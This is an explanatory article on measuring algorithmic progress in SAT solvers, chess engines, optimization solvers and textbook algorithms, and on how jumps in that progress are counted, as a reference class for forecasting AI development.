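# Algorithmic progress in SAT solving, chess engines and other software as a reference class for AI

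## What counts as software progress, and how a jump is measured

Algorithmic progress is improvement in a computer's performance at a task that comes from better methods and better code on the same hardware. Hardware progress is the improvement the same program gets from a faster or larger machine. People have kept good enough records to tell the two apart for a handful of tasks, including playing chess, factoring large numbers into primes, and finding the cheapest schedule for a factory.

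Forecasters disagree about whether artificial intelligence will improve steadily or whether a single advance will carry one system far ahead of everything before it. To judge between these views, they look for a reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate how a new case is likely to go. Because AI is software, the records of other software are an obvious candidate. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, asked whether progress in algorithms tends to be "smooth or lumpy", because the size of past jumps bears on how abruptly powerful AI might arrive and on whether a group that gets ahead will stay ahead. More recently, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites work on solvers and game programs as evidence that algorithms have mattered about as much as hardware.

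### Separating the program from the machine

The cleaner way to measure software progress is to rerun old and new programs on one machine. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, did this for mixed integer programming (MIP), the problem of finding the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, must be whole numbers. They ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern desktop processor and compared their running times on each problem. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new solvers were about 50 times faster, all of it due to software. To measure the effect of hardware, they ran an old program on a Pentium III and on the modern machine. It ran about 20 times faster on the modern machine on average, though the factor ranged from 7 to more than 45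 depending on the problem and on how busy the processor was.

The measured gain depends on the machine used, because programmers write for the computers they have. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring this effect with two matches. In the first, the old program runs on the hardware of its own day, and the experimenter finds how little computing power the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much computing power the old program needs to keep up. Christiano imagined the new program winning the first match with 1% of the old machine's computing power, a hundredfold gain, and the old program needing 10,000 times the new machine's computing power in the second. The gap between those factors would reflect adaptation to bigger computers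 rather than improvements that help on any computer. Hippke had already run something close to the first match. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that the modern chess program Stockfish, on a 1994 personal computer, reaches the level at which IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

Reruns also need an old program that still works. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared searching for twenty-year-old source code to "digging through a burnt library". They asked colleagues for copies from old disks. The source code of one leading solver from 2003 seems to be lost.

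Where reruns are impossible, researchers estimate how much of the total improvement faster machines would have produced anyway and attribute the rest to software. The result depends heavily on that estimate. In chess, Grace put the hardware's share at roughly half and called the evidence very noisy. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) related the strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 to the computing power behind them, and found that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. But algorithms improved over the same years as hardware, and a regression on computing power alone also picks up the effect of anything that rose alongside it, so the 88% is better read as an upper limit. Grace noted a similar problem in an older analysis, in which two historians of computer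 chess matched the rating gains of 1978 to 1989 to the deeper search that faster machines allowed, leaving roughly no software progress in eleven years.

Software progress may also depend on hardware in a way that neither method corrects for. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* that decent ideas for better algorithms may always be plentiful but hard to explore on slow computers. If so, some of the gain measured as software progress in a rerun also depended on hardware, because researchers needed faster machines to find out which ideas worked.

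### Counting a jump in years

A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, and its size is that number of years. The research group AI Impacts set out the procedure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Divide the gain since the last record by the earlier yearly rate, then subtract the years that actually passed:

discontinuity = (gain since the last record ÷ earlier gain per year) − years elapsed

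In a hypothetical example, the best scheduling program can schedule 100 tasks within an hour in 2000 and 3,200 in 2010. That is five doublings in ten years, or one every two years. In 2012 a new version schedules 409,600 tasks, which is 128 times the previous record, or seven doublings. Those seven doublings would have taken 14 years at the old pace but took only two, so the new version is a 12-year discontinuity.

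If the forecaster had instead drawn a straight line through the first two points, the earlier rate would be 310 tasks a year. The gain of 406,400 tasks would then equal about 1,311 years of progress at that rate, and the discontinuity would be 1,309 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and anything above that large, so the same program's jump is moderate with an exponential fit and large with a linear one. Two earlier points are not enough to tell which curve is right. In ambiguous cases AI Impacts leans towards the exponential, which gives the smaller figure here, and it calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judges it to be a clear break from a well-established trend.

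Because the formula subtracts elapsed years, it returns zero when a field makes no progress for thirty years and then makes thirty years' worth in an afternoon. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) found that hardware improved smoothly, while the textbook algorithms it studied improved in large, infrequent steps. A history of such steps can still contain few discontinuities by this measure.

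### How the measure changes the verdict

A chess program searches a branching tree of possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. Doubling its speed doubles the number of positions it can examine in a given time, but not the depth of the search, because one more level takes roughly a sixfold increase in speed. It does not double playing strength either. Players measure strength by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. In *Useful data*, Stockfish's developers report almost the same gain per doubling from a direct test, in which eight times the thinking time (three doublings) added 218 points.

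A chart of positions per second therefore curves steeply upwards, while a chart of Elo for the same programs rises in a straight line. Measuring jumps in years of progress removes part of this difference, because a sudden speed-up is the same number of years ahead of trend on both charts as long as each doubling of speed adds the same number of Elo points. But a jump then has to be very big to register. Grace put the long-run gain of chess programs at around fifty Elo points a year, so a ten-year jump requires a sudden gain of more than 500 points. At 73 points per doubling, that is equivalent to making the program over a hundred times faster.

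The number of Elo points gained per doubling of computing power is not constant, however. In the discussion below Christiano's post, Hippke put it at about 300 when computing power is very scarce and about 30 some ten doublings later. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a post on a computer-chess forum, Blass put it at almost nothing for today's top programs. For programs this strong, even a large advance in search would hardly raise their Elo ratings.

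Tests of two Stockfish releases show that two sensible measures of progress can give very different results. Playing from one standard set of openings, version 17 beat version 14 by about 165 Elo points in ten-second games and about 164 in one-minute games, so the improvement in Elo was about the same. The developers also calculated that, to match version 17, version 14 would need about 6 times as much time in the short games and 16 times as much in the longer ones.

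Time limits make jumps in solver speed hard to measure. When a solver runs out of time on a problem, the experimenter learns only that the true running time is longer than the limit. Grace reprints historical running times, on unspecified hardware, for SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. On one formula, the 1994 entry is a failure to finish within 3,000 seconds, and the 1996 entry is 0.21 seconds. The speed-up was at least 14,000-fold, but its exact size is unknown, and treating the timeout as infinite time would make it infinite.

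Koch and colleagues calculated how much this lets a researcher choose the result. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 MIP problems in a standard collection within a day. To compute an average speed-up over the whole collection, one has to assign those failures a running time, either the time limit or, as some competitions do, a multiple of it as a penalty. This table gives the resulting speed-ups, with the same solvers and problems in every cell.

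| Time limit | Failure counts as the limit | Failure counts as 10 times the limit | Failure counts as 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

They chose not to publish any of these as the answer. They reported the factor of 50 for problems that both generations could solve and, separately, the share of problems that only the new solvers could solve. The second number is more useful for studying jumps, and no rate of progress captures it.

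Averaging over many problems, by contrast, makes progress look smoother. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), describe a commercial benchmark of 1,892 MIP problems on which solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. They attribute this strikingly even trend partly to pooling many problems of varying difficulty. Any one problem may have gone from hopeless to easy in a single release, but different problems did so in different years, so the average rose smoothly. A forecaster has reason to look at the average when asking about the general usefulness of AI, but progress on single problems is the closer comparison for one particular dangerous capability.

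The size of even a purely mathematical improvement depends on the size of the problem. Sherry and Thompson looked at methods for finding the item in a collection nearest to a given one. These methods have improved by a factor of 15 for a collection of a hundred items and about 4 million for a collection of a hundred million, because the number of steps the better methods need grows much more slowly with the size of the collection.

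### Which cases get into the record

All of this assumes that the recorded cases are typical, which there is good reason to doubt. Koch and colleagues point out that problems usually enter a test collection because solvers failed to finish them quickly at the first attempt. Hard problems tend to show the largest speed-ups, and experimenters raise the measured speed-up further by discarding problems that have become too easy to time. Developers also tune new solvers to the public collections, an advantage the old solvers never had. However, engineers formulate their problems with current solvers in mind, so problems that would have been hopeless at the time are under-represented, which lowers the measured speed-up.

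The same thing happens with whole fields, because people report on algorithms that have improved a lot. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US President wrote that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors, but Sherry and Thompson trace the supporting data to a single example, linear solvers. Grace recommends trusting competitions, whose organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results, over surveys that pick their problems afterwards. In SAT, competition results showed improvements of 5–15% a year, much slower than those in the retrospective surveys.

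Sherry and Thompson's remedy was to take every family of algorithms discussed in 57 textbooks, 113 families in all. About half had improved little or not at all. But they included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes chess programs.

Chess may have the opposite selection bias. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that an unusually long history of steady measurement is a sign of slow progress. If one breakthrough had settled computer chess in 1970, there would be no fifty-year rating series to study. The objection applies to any software case that researchers choose for its long, consistent data, and means that progress in such cases will look smoother than in software generally.

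The best-known collection of jumps outside software has the opposite bias. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, many of them physical records such as the size of the largest ships, the top speed of aircraft and the energy explosives release per unit of weight. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats the share that did, 20 of the 38, as roughly an upper bound for technology in general. If chess ratings look smoother than ship sizes, part of the difference may come from how people picked the two series.

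## Surveys across many algorithms

*Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 review of federal computing research by the US President's council of scientists, said that algorithms had outrun hardware. Its evidence, given in a sidebar, was an observation by Martin Grötschel, a German expert in optimization. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and programs of 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors supplied a factor of about 1,000 of this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Spread evenly over the fifteen years, that is 58% a year from hardware and slightly more than a doubling every year from algorithms. UW CSE's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) reports that Ed Lazowska, who co-chaired the working group behind the review, said a few months later that algorithms made even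 the gains of Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, "look trivial".

The council was more careful about other fields, calling progress in speech recognition, translation and chess difficult to quantify because programs had improved in quality as much as in speed. Grace suspected that Grötschel's planning problem was a showcase for large speed-ups. Her report and Sherry and Thompson's survey both cover a much wider range of problems, in very different ways.

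### Grace's six domains

Grace wrote her report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI was interested in the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design, the improved AI does the same, and so on. Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the key issue was how much an AI would gain by using each improvement to improve itself further, and MIRI's *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* gives this question as the reason for collecting the data. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. She added that the true pace could differ, since superhuman researchers would be more productive and investment would probably grow.

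The six domains are SAT solvers, game programs (chess and Go), factoring, physics simulations, optimization solvers and machine learning. Grace compiled competition results, rating lists, factoring records, slides from solver developers and emails from researchers rather than rerunning old programs. She called the outcome "a collection of first glances". In the online discussion of her report, one commenter supposed that Grace chose the domains largely by where data were easiest to get.

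Her main finding is that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, which means software accounts for between a third and a half of the total, counted in doublings of performance. This fits chess, Go and physics simulations, where the split was roughly even, better than it fits the solvers. Software doubled the speed of the integer programming solvers in her sample every year, which is twice the gain from hardware if hardware doubles in speed every two years. Software gains in SAT competitions were 5–15% a year, less than half the gain from hardware. She could not separate the two for factoring, and for machine learning she mostly reported accuracy without dividing the gains between software and hardware. The main finding therefore rests mainly on games and physics, and the physics data are the weakest in the report.

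The figures for magnetic fusion simulations come from a chart in the U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2004). In magnetic fusion, magnetic fields confine a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. The chart's vertical axis is "effective speed", which counts gains from better algorithms as if they came from faster computers. Hardware gains follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and other improvements add about as much again. Grace noted that the chart comes with little explanation and that its makers probably selected examples that showed progress.

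They were seeking money for both computers and algorithm research, so they had a strong reason to show that both had produced gains. The executive summary calls for "major new investment" in simulation. *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report* (Jardin, 2003) presents the fusion chart alongside a request for 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, and for about $20 million a year over five to fifteen years to build a complete model of a fusion reactor.

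The split is much less even in another example from the 2004 document, simulations of spin systems, which are simplified models of magnets. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers alone would have sped up these simulations by a factor of a thousand, or about 32% a year. Better algorithms contributed a further factor of ten million, or about 91% a year. A third chart, on combustion, labels the individual advances, which are about half a dozen named methods over two decades. One is adaptive mesh refinement, which computes in fine detail only where the simulation needs it. The document's editor showed this chart again in a talk, Keyes (2012). Grace called the evidence on jumps in physics ambiguous.

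Across the other domains she found mostly small improvements that formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Progress varied from year to year but was rarely zero. It was steadiest in chess, Go and factoring, although chess progress was irregular in the last five years of the data. Progress on individual SAT problems differed widely, and some releases of integer programming solvers brought more than five times as much progress as others. Her SAT competition data covered only 2007 to 2011, too short a period to show whether performance on a given problem improves steadily or in rare large steps.

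Grace warned that many of her estimates are likely to be optimistic, because people tend to report on fast-moving fields and because qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than others, especially when developers try to improve the measure. She thought an optimistic sample was still useful for showing how fast progress can be. A bigger difficulty for MIRI's question is that nearly all the data describe results. Estimating returns to research, meaning how much software improves for each proportional increase in effort, also requires knowing how many people worked on a problem and for how long, and Grace had very little data on that.

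The data also stop in 2013. Grace wrote that machine learning's gains in percentage accuracy were diminishing steeply, and AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* notes that progress in the field has since sped up.

### Sherry and Thompson's textbook algorithms

Sherry and Thompson chose their 57 textbooks by looking at the courses of 20 leading computer science departments and picking 11 areas that most of them taught. For each area, they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s, except in early decades when the area had no textbooks. Each problem discussed in a textbook became a family if at least one research paper had addressed it directly. For example, sorting a list by comparing its items is one family with 18 algorithms. Sherry and Thompson then traced the history of the 113 families through more than 1,100 research papers.

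They did not run any of these algorithms. For each one they recorded the asymptotic running time, which describes how the number of steps grows as the problem gets larger. An algorithm that compares every item in a list with every other needs about n² steps for n items, so ten times as many items take a hundred times as many steps. Only a discovery that lowered this growth in the worst case counted as an improvement, and the average family had 1.44 of them after its first algorithm. To get a yearly rate, they compared the steps that the old and new methods need at a chosen problem size and spread the gain over the t years in between:

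yearly improvement = (steps with the old method ÷ steps with the new method)^(1/t) − 1

Suppose that over thirty years researchers replace a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n steps, where log n is the number of halvings needed to reduce n to 1.

| Items | Steps at n² | Steps at n log n | Speed-up | Yearly rate over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | about 100 | 17% |
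| 1 million | 1 trillion | about 20 million | about 50,000 | 43% |

Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the survey, puts the gain in processor speed since 1978 at about 50,000-fold. That is 32% a year through 2017, when their hardware series ends. The same algorithmic discovery gives a smaller speedup than hardware at a thousand items and a larger one at a million.

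The whole sample shows the same pattern.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family overtook hardware only at about a trillion items. Just under half of the families were stagnant and improved little even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In these fast-improving families, the first algorithm typically needed exponential time, meaning that each additional item multiplies the number of steps, and a later algorithm avoided that growth. The earlier draft had 128 families instead of 113, and the shares that beat hardware were nearly the same (17%, 30% and 45%), so the results do not depend much on how the families are divided.

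An average yearly rate doesn't show when the gains arrived. The maximum subarray problem asks for the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, in 1977, took n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 researchers had cut this to n², then n log n, and finally n, where progress stopped because any method has to read all n numbers. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillion-fold gain within five years and none afterwards, but averaged from 1977 to 2019 it becomes 93% a year.

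Many of the families with no progress may also have reached their limit, some with their first algorithm. Emily Liu and colleagues at MIT checked which problems in this collection already have an algorithm that is provably impossible to beat asymptotically. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up survey, reports the share of such problems as 64%, while another, *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), reports it as around half. A forecaster would therefore need to check whether a better algorithm was possible before treating a stagnant family as evidence that research is slow. The same limits may help explain why progress slowed after the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the families then known.

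### What step counts and benchmarks leave out

Asymptotic running times ignore constant factors. In the example above, if each step of the new method took 100 times as long as one of the old method's, the gain at a thousand items would vanish, and the gain at a million would fall from 50,000 to 500. To see whether this happens often, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed full step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, mostly from program outlines in the original papers. They found almost no systematic growth in the constants. The remaining families may be worse, because a complicated algorithm is more likely to have large constants and less likely to come with a step count. For instance, the theoretically fastest ways of multiplying matrices have such large constants that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation.

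Step counts also leave out gains from better engineering and gains on typical rather than worst-case problems. Sherry and Thompson recorded no progress when a new algorithm replaced one exponential running time with a smaller one, reasoning that neither algorithm could finish a large problem. Every known SAT algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, so under this rule decades of work on SAT solvers would count as no progress, even though current solvers handle many industrial problems that earlier ones could not.

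Rerunning real programs on real problems measures all of these gains together. But a benchmark exists only where enough people cared about a problem to collect instances and keep the results, so benchmark histories leave out neglected problems. Textbooks include more of them, though their authors may also skip problems on which nobody has made progress.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* draws on both kinds of study and finds that better algorithms often amount to a doubling of computing power every one to two years, with wide variation between fields. The median textbook algorithm family improves more slowly. At a million items, it improves by 15% a year, which means a doubling every five years, and even at a billion items a doubling takes almost three. The faster rate describes problems that attracted a lot of attention, as AI does, so it may be the better guide to AI, but it is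 not the normal rate for software.

### Memory, parallel machines and approximate answers

A count of steps also ignores the time a processor spends waiting for data from memory, which on many problems is much of the total. Rome and colleagues therefore repeated the survey for memory use, with 118 families and more than 800 algorithms. They worked out most of the memory requirements themselves, because only 14% of the papers introducing the algorithms had done so. In nearly 80% of the families, memory needs have not fallen since the first algorithm. There was often little to gain, since in 84% of families the best algorithm's working memory grows no faster than the size of the problem. Where algorithms did improve, they improved faster than the access speed of memory chips, which has risen by about 3% a year since 2000. In most cases they also improved faster than the chips' capacity, which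 has grown by 24% a year.

In 17% of the families, no single algorithm is best on both time and memory, and this share has risen by about 1.8 percentage points a decade. In these families, a programmer who switches to the algorithm with the fewest steps may need more memory and gain less speed than expected from the step count.

Parallel algorithms, which divide the work among many processors, exist for over half of the problems, according to a 2024 thesis by D. Tontici that Li and colleagues summarise. The speed-up is ten- or a hundredfold on a personal computer and about a millionfold on a supercomputer. These algorithms do not reduce the total amount of work, so the gain depends on having more hardware.

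Li and colleagues studied approximate algorithms, which Sherry and Thompson had excluded. These algorithms give an answer within a known distance of the correct one. For example, the travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and find a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Only about 20% of the 118 problems have benefited from approximation. For any given problem size and error tolerance, 85–90% show no noticeable speed-up, several improved by more than 1,000% a year, and very few fall in between.

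Deep learning also produces approximate answers, and Li and colleagues see their results as a reason for scepticism about how widely it can find good ones. They plausibly expect that many functions learned by AI will lack guarantees and may be less robust than the algorithms they replace, but this does not imply that machine learning will rarely find fast and accurate approximations. Li and colleagues included only algorithms with an analysed running time and error bound, and only 28 of the 118 problems had a relevant one. Chess programs would also be excluded, because nobody has proved how far their moves are from the best ones.

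## SAT solvers

A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds true/false values for its variables that make it true or proves that there are none. Engineers use solvers to check designs. For example, they write a formula that is true exactly when a circuit reaches a faulty state within fifty clock cycles. Any solution then describes a bug, and a proof that none exists rules the bug out for those fifty cycles. The problems in SAT-Race, an early solver competition, came from IBM's checks of this kind, processor verification and codebreaking.

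*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakthrough around 2000 that improved practical SAT solving by orders of magnitude, followed by continuous progress. SAT researchers disagree about how much solvers have improved since the breakthrough.

### How a solver searches

Solvers work on formulas made of clauses. A clause is a list of conditions of which at least one must hold, and the formula is true when every clause holds. The following formula has five variables, a to e, and five clauses:

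1. not a, or not c, or d
2. not a, or not c, or not d
3. not a, or c, or e
4. not a, or c, or not e
5. a, or b

In the early 1990s the dominant method was backtracking search. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what the clauses force, and undoes its latest guess when it reaches a contradiction. Suppose it guesses in alphabetical order and tries "true" first. Setting a and b to true forces nothing. Setting c to true makes clause 1 require d and clause 2 forbid it, which is a dead end. Setting c to false makes clause 3 require e and clause 4 forbid it, which is another dead end. The solver goes back to b, sets it to false, and runs into the same two dead ends, although b had nothing to do with them. It sets a to false only after that. Clause 5 then forces b to be true, and the solver finishes the formula after four dead ends.

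Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) adds a step at each dead end. The solver works out which guesses caused the contradiction and records the reason as a new clause. At the first dead end, clauses 1 and 2 clash over d whenever a and c are both true, so the solver adds:

6. not a, or not c

This clause doesn't mention b, so the solver can jump back past b to its guess about a. With a true, clause 6 forces c to be false, and clauses 3 and 4 then require e to be both true and false. Clauses 3 and 4 together imply "not a, or c", which combines with clause 6 to give "not a". The solver sets a to false and finishes after two dead ends instead of four.

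Clause 6 rules out 8 of the 32 possible assignments, including the four with b false that backtracking had to rule out separately. The saving grows quickly with the number of irrelevant guesses. With twenty variables like b between a and c, backtracking would hit about two million dead ends and CDCL would still hit two. But if every dead end depends on all the guesses before it, each learned clause is so long that it rules out almost nothing, and CDCL saves hardly any work.

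Donald Knuth wrote a backtracking solver and a conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) solver in the same style, without hardware-specific optimizations, so comparing them gives a fair idea of how much the newer method helped. Fichte and colleagues ran both on 200 problems, using a 2019 machine and a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The backtracking solver solved 4 problems and the CDCL solver solved 98.

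### From GRASP to Chaff, and later additions

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced clause learning in 1996 with a solver called GRASP. GRASP chose each guess by looking for the value that would satisfy the most clauses, which took a lot of computation. Chaff, released in 2001, used a rule that took much less computation and favoured variables involved in recent dead ends. It also saved work on checking clauses. A clause cannot force anything while two of its conditions are still open, so Chaff watched only two conditions in each clause and ignored the clause until one of them failed. This second change let the solver get through far more of the search in the same time, without adding any new reasoning.

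*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) traces what later winners of the annual competitions added. The 2005 winner added a preprocessor called SatELite to an existing solver, MiniSat. SatELite simplifies a formula before the search begins, mainly by eliminating variables. In the example above, eliminating d merges clauses 1 and 2 into "not a, or not c", and eliminating e merges clauses 3 and 4 into "not a, or c". Eliminating c then leaves "not a", so preprocessing solves this formula without any guesses.

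The 2007 winner, RSat, often restarted its search, dropping all its current guesses but keeping the clauses it had learned. This helps when an early guess was bad. From 2009, winning solvers also simplified the formula during the search. Glucose, which won in 2011 and 2012, was better at deciding which learned clauses to keep. The 2016 winner, a version of MapleSAT, alternated between restarting rarely, which suits formulas that have a solution, and restarting often, which suits formulas that have none. By 2020 the leading solvers also used local search, which starts from a complete assignment and changes one variable at a time.

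### Thirty years of winners on one machine

Both creators of GRASP have argued that SAT solving has seen "no major performance breakthrough" in close to two decades, Marques-Silva in a 2019 talk and Sakallah at a 2023 seminar. Biere and colleagues set up their museum of old solvers to refute this. They collected past competition winners, repaired the code so it would compile and give correct answers, and ran every solver on the same processors with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The table shows how many problems a selection of the solvers finished, using results from Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*. The last column covers competition problems that the organisers collected for an anniversary in 2022.

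| Solver | 2004 problems (324) | 2022 problems (400) | Anniversary collection (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1, 1992 | 9 | 14 | 831 |
| POSIT, 1995 | 3 | 24 | 865 |
| GRASP, 1997 | 5 | 7 | 795 |
| Chaff, 2001 | – | 47 | 1,715 |
| SatELite with MiniSat, 2005 | 165 | 148 | 2,598 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 210 | 190 | 3,027 |
| Glucose, 2011 | 246 | 191 | 3,214 |
| MapleSAT, 2016 | 247 | 237 | 3,570 |
| MapleSAT, 2018 | 248 | 237 | 3,640 |
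| Kissat, 2020 | 264 | 276 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | 264 | 284 | 3,953 |

Performance kept improving. The 2021 winner solved almost twice as many of the 2022 problems as the 2005 winner did, and its developers could not have tuned it on problems that came out a year later. But measured progress on the 2004 problems nearly stopped after 2011, because the solvers had run out of hard but feasible problems to solve.

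Marques-Silva and Sakallah's position is still defensible if a breakthrough means a single large improvement. Chaff solved about twice as many problems as the best earlier solver on both of the larger collections, and no winner since 2005 has come close to doubling the previous record. Biere and colleagues also cite a test by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva on MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. The winners of 2016 to 2020 were no better than MiniSat as components of MaxSAT programs, except on two families of problems. The museum's curators acknowledge that they have an interest in the outcome too, since they all develop competing solvers or help to run the competitions.

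GRASP introduced clause learning, the field's most important idea, but surprisingly it solved fewer problems than the 1992 backtracking solver on all three collections. Clause learning seems to have helped on large problems only after Chaff made the individual steps fast, five years later.

Biere and colleagues describe slow improvement in most years, with a jump every three to five years. On the 2022 problems, the winners from 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237, while the 2020 solver Kissat solved 276. The gain from 2008 to 2018 averaged 4.7 problems a year, so Kissat's 39 extra problems equaled about eight years of progress at that rate. That progress took only two years, so the discontinuity was about six years, less than the ten that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

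With the solvers of 1992 and 1995 as the earlier trend, the same calculation puts Chaff about one year ahead on the 2022 problems and about 69 years ahead on the anniversary collection. The two older solvers differ by only 34 problems out of 5,355, so the earlier rate of progress is close to zero and any later gain equals many years of progress at that rate.

Some jumps come from the choice of problems. The 2023 winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, solved 285 of that year's 400 problems, 53 more than the 2022 winner could, but on the 2022 problems it solved nine fewer than the 2022 winner. Its main addition, a technique that shortens formulas by introducing new variables, works well on certain combinatorial puzzles. Competitors may submit their own problems, and Biere and colleagues suspected that several teams had submitted puzzles of that kind.

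### Single problems and the average

Grace measured how much faster solvers became on problems they could already solve, which counts of solved problems do not show. She found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, and compared the best time on each with the best time two years earlier. On average the problems took 35% less time, or 19% less per year. The reduction was 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. By comparison, a processor that doubles in speed every two years cuts running times by 29% a year. The organisers changed machines in 2011, which may explain some of the faster improvement in the second period, though Grace thought the change was too small to explain the difference. The overall reduction of 19% a year is higher than the 5–15% in her summary, and she does not explain the discrepancy.

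The reductions in solving time on individual problems were spread almost evenly between zero and nearly 100%, and a few problems took two to ten times longer than before. Performance improved by 24% a year on problems that had taken more than 100 seconds and by 9% a year on those that had taken less than a second.

By contrast, the time needed to solve one formula, bf1355-638, fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speed-up of about 16,000 times. These figures come from a set of historical times collected by Marques-Silva, who chose his examples to show rapid progress and did not say which machines he used. However, in a later comparison he reported 311 seconds for POSIT and 0.02 seconds for GRASP on the same formula, which is nearly the same ratio.

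Performance on a single problem can jump like this because a new technique may remove what made the formula hard. In the worked example with twenty irrelevant variables, clause learning reduces the number of dead ends from two million to two, a millionfold improvement. It doesn't help with formulas that are hard for other reasons. None of the solvers Marques-Silva listed from 1994 to 2008 could solve c6288, another of his examples.

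Such jumps also barely affect Grace's average. She averaged the ratio of the new time to the old one, which cannot fall below zero, so one problem out of 189 can lower the average by at most about half a percent, even if its running time drops to nothing. With a geometric mean, which gives full weight to large speed-ups, a single 16,000-fold speed-up would have produced an average improvement of about 5%. She also excluded timeouts, which leaves out the biggest jumps, where problems go from unsolvable to solved.

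### Old programs on new machines

The museum held hardware constant, so its results cannot show how software progress compares with hardware progress. Fichte and colleagues compared the two with a time-leap test, running old solvers on a new machine and new solvers on an old one. The old solvers were GRASP, siege (2003) and an early version of Chaff, and the new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSAT (2019). The old machine was a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a 3-gigahertz server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

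The table gives the number of problems solved. The virtual best solver is an imaginary solver that picks the fastest real solver in its group for each problem, so it solves every problem that any of them can solve.

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Best old solver | 73 | 93 |
| Virtual best of the old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Best new solver | 106 | 195 |
| Virtual best of the new solvers | 124 | 198 |

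The best new solver on the old machine solved 106 instances, compared with 93 for the best old solver on the new machine. When an instance counted as solved if any solver in the group solved it (the "virtual best solver"), the two groups tied at 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

New hardware and new software each add 37 problems to the original 87, but together they add 111. A third of the total gain therefore appeared only when new programs ran on new machines, and can't be credited to either alone. The true share may be larger, because the combination solved 198 of the 200 problems and had almost no room to improve. This is the adaptation to bigger computers that Christiano wanted to measure in chess. MapleSAT, the 2019 champion, was the best of the new solvers on the new machine but the worst on the old one, where it solved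 only 77 problems. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. GRASP solved just three more problems on the new machine than on the old one.

The memory limit favored software over hardware in the comparison. It matched a typical computer from around 2002, although the 2019 machine had 128 gigabytes, so the old solvers benefited from its faster processor but not its extra memory. Raising the limit to one gigabyte made very little difference in the runs where Fichte and colleagues tried it, but they had also avoided recent problems that were too large for the old machine. In the museum's reruns, the 2021 winner needed up to 8.6 gigabytes for a problem from 2022. New software on a 1999 computer would have run out of memory on problems of that size.

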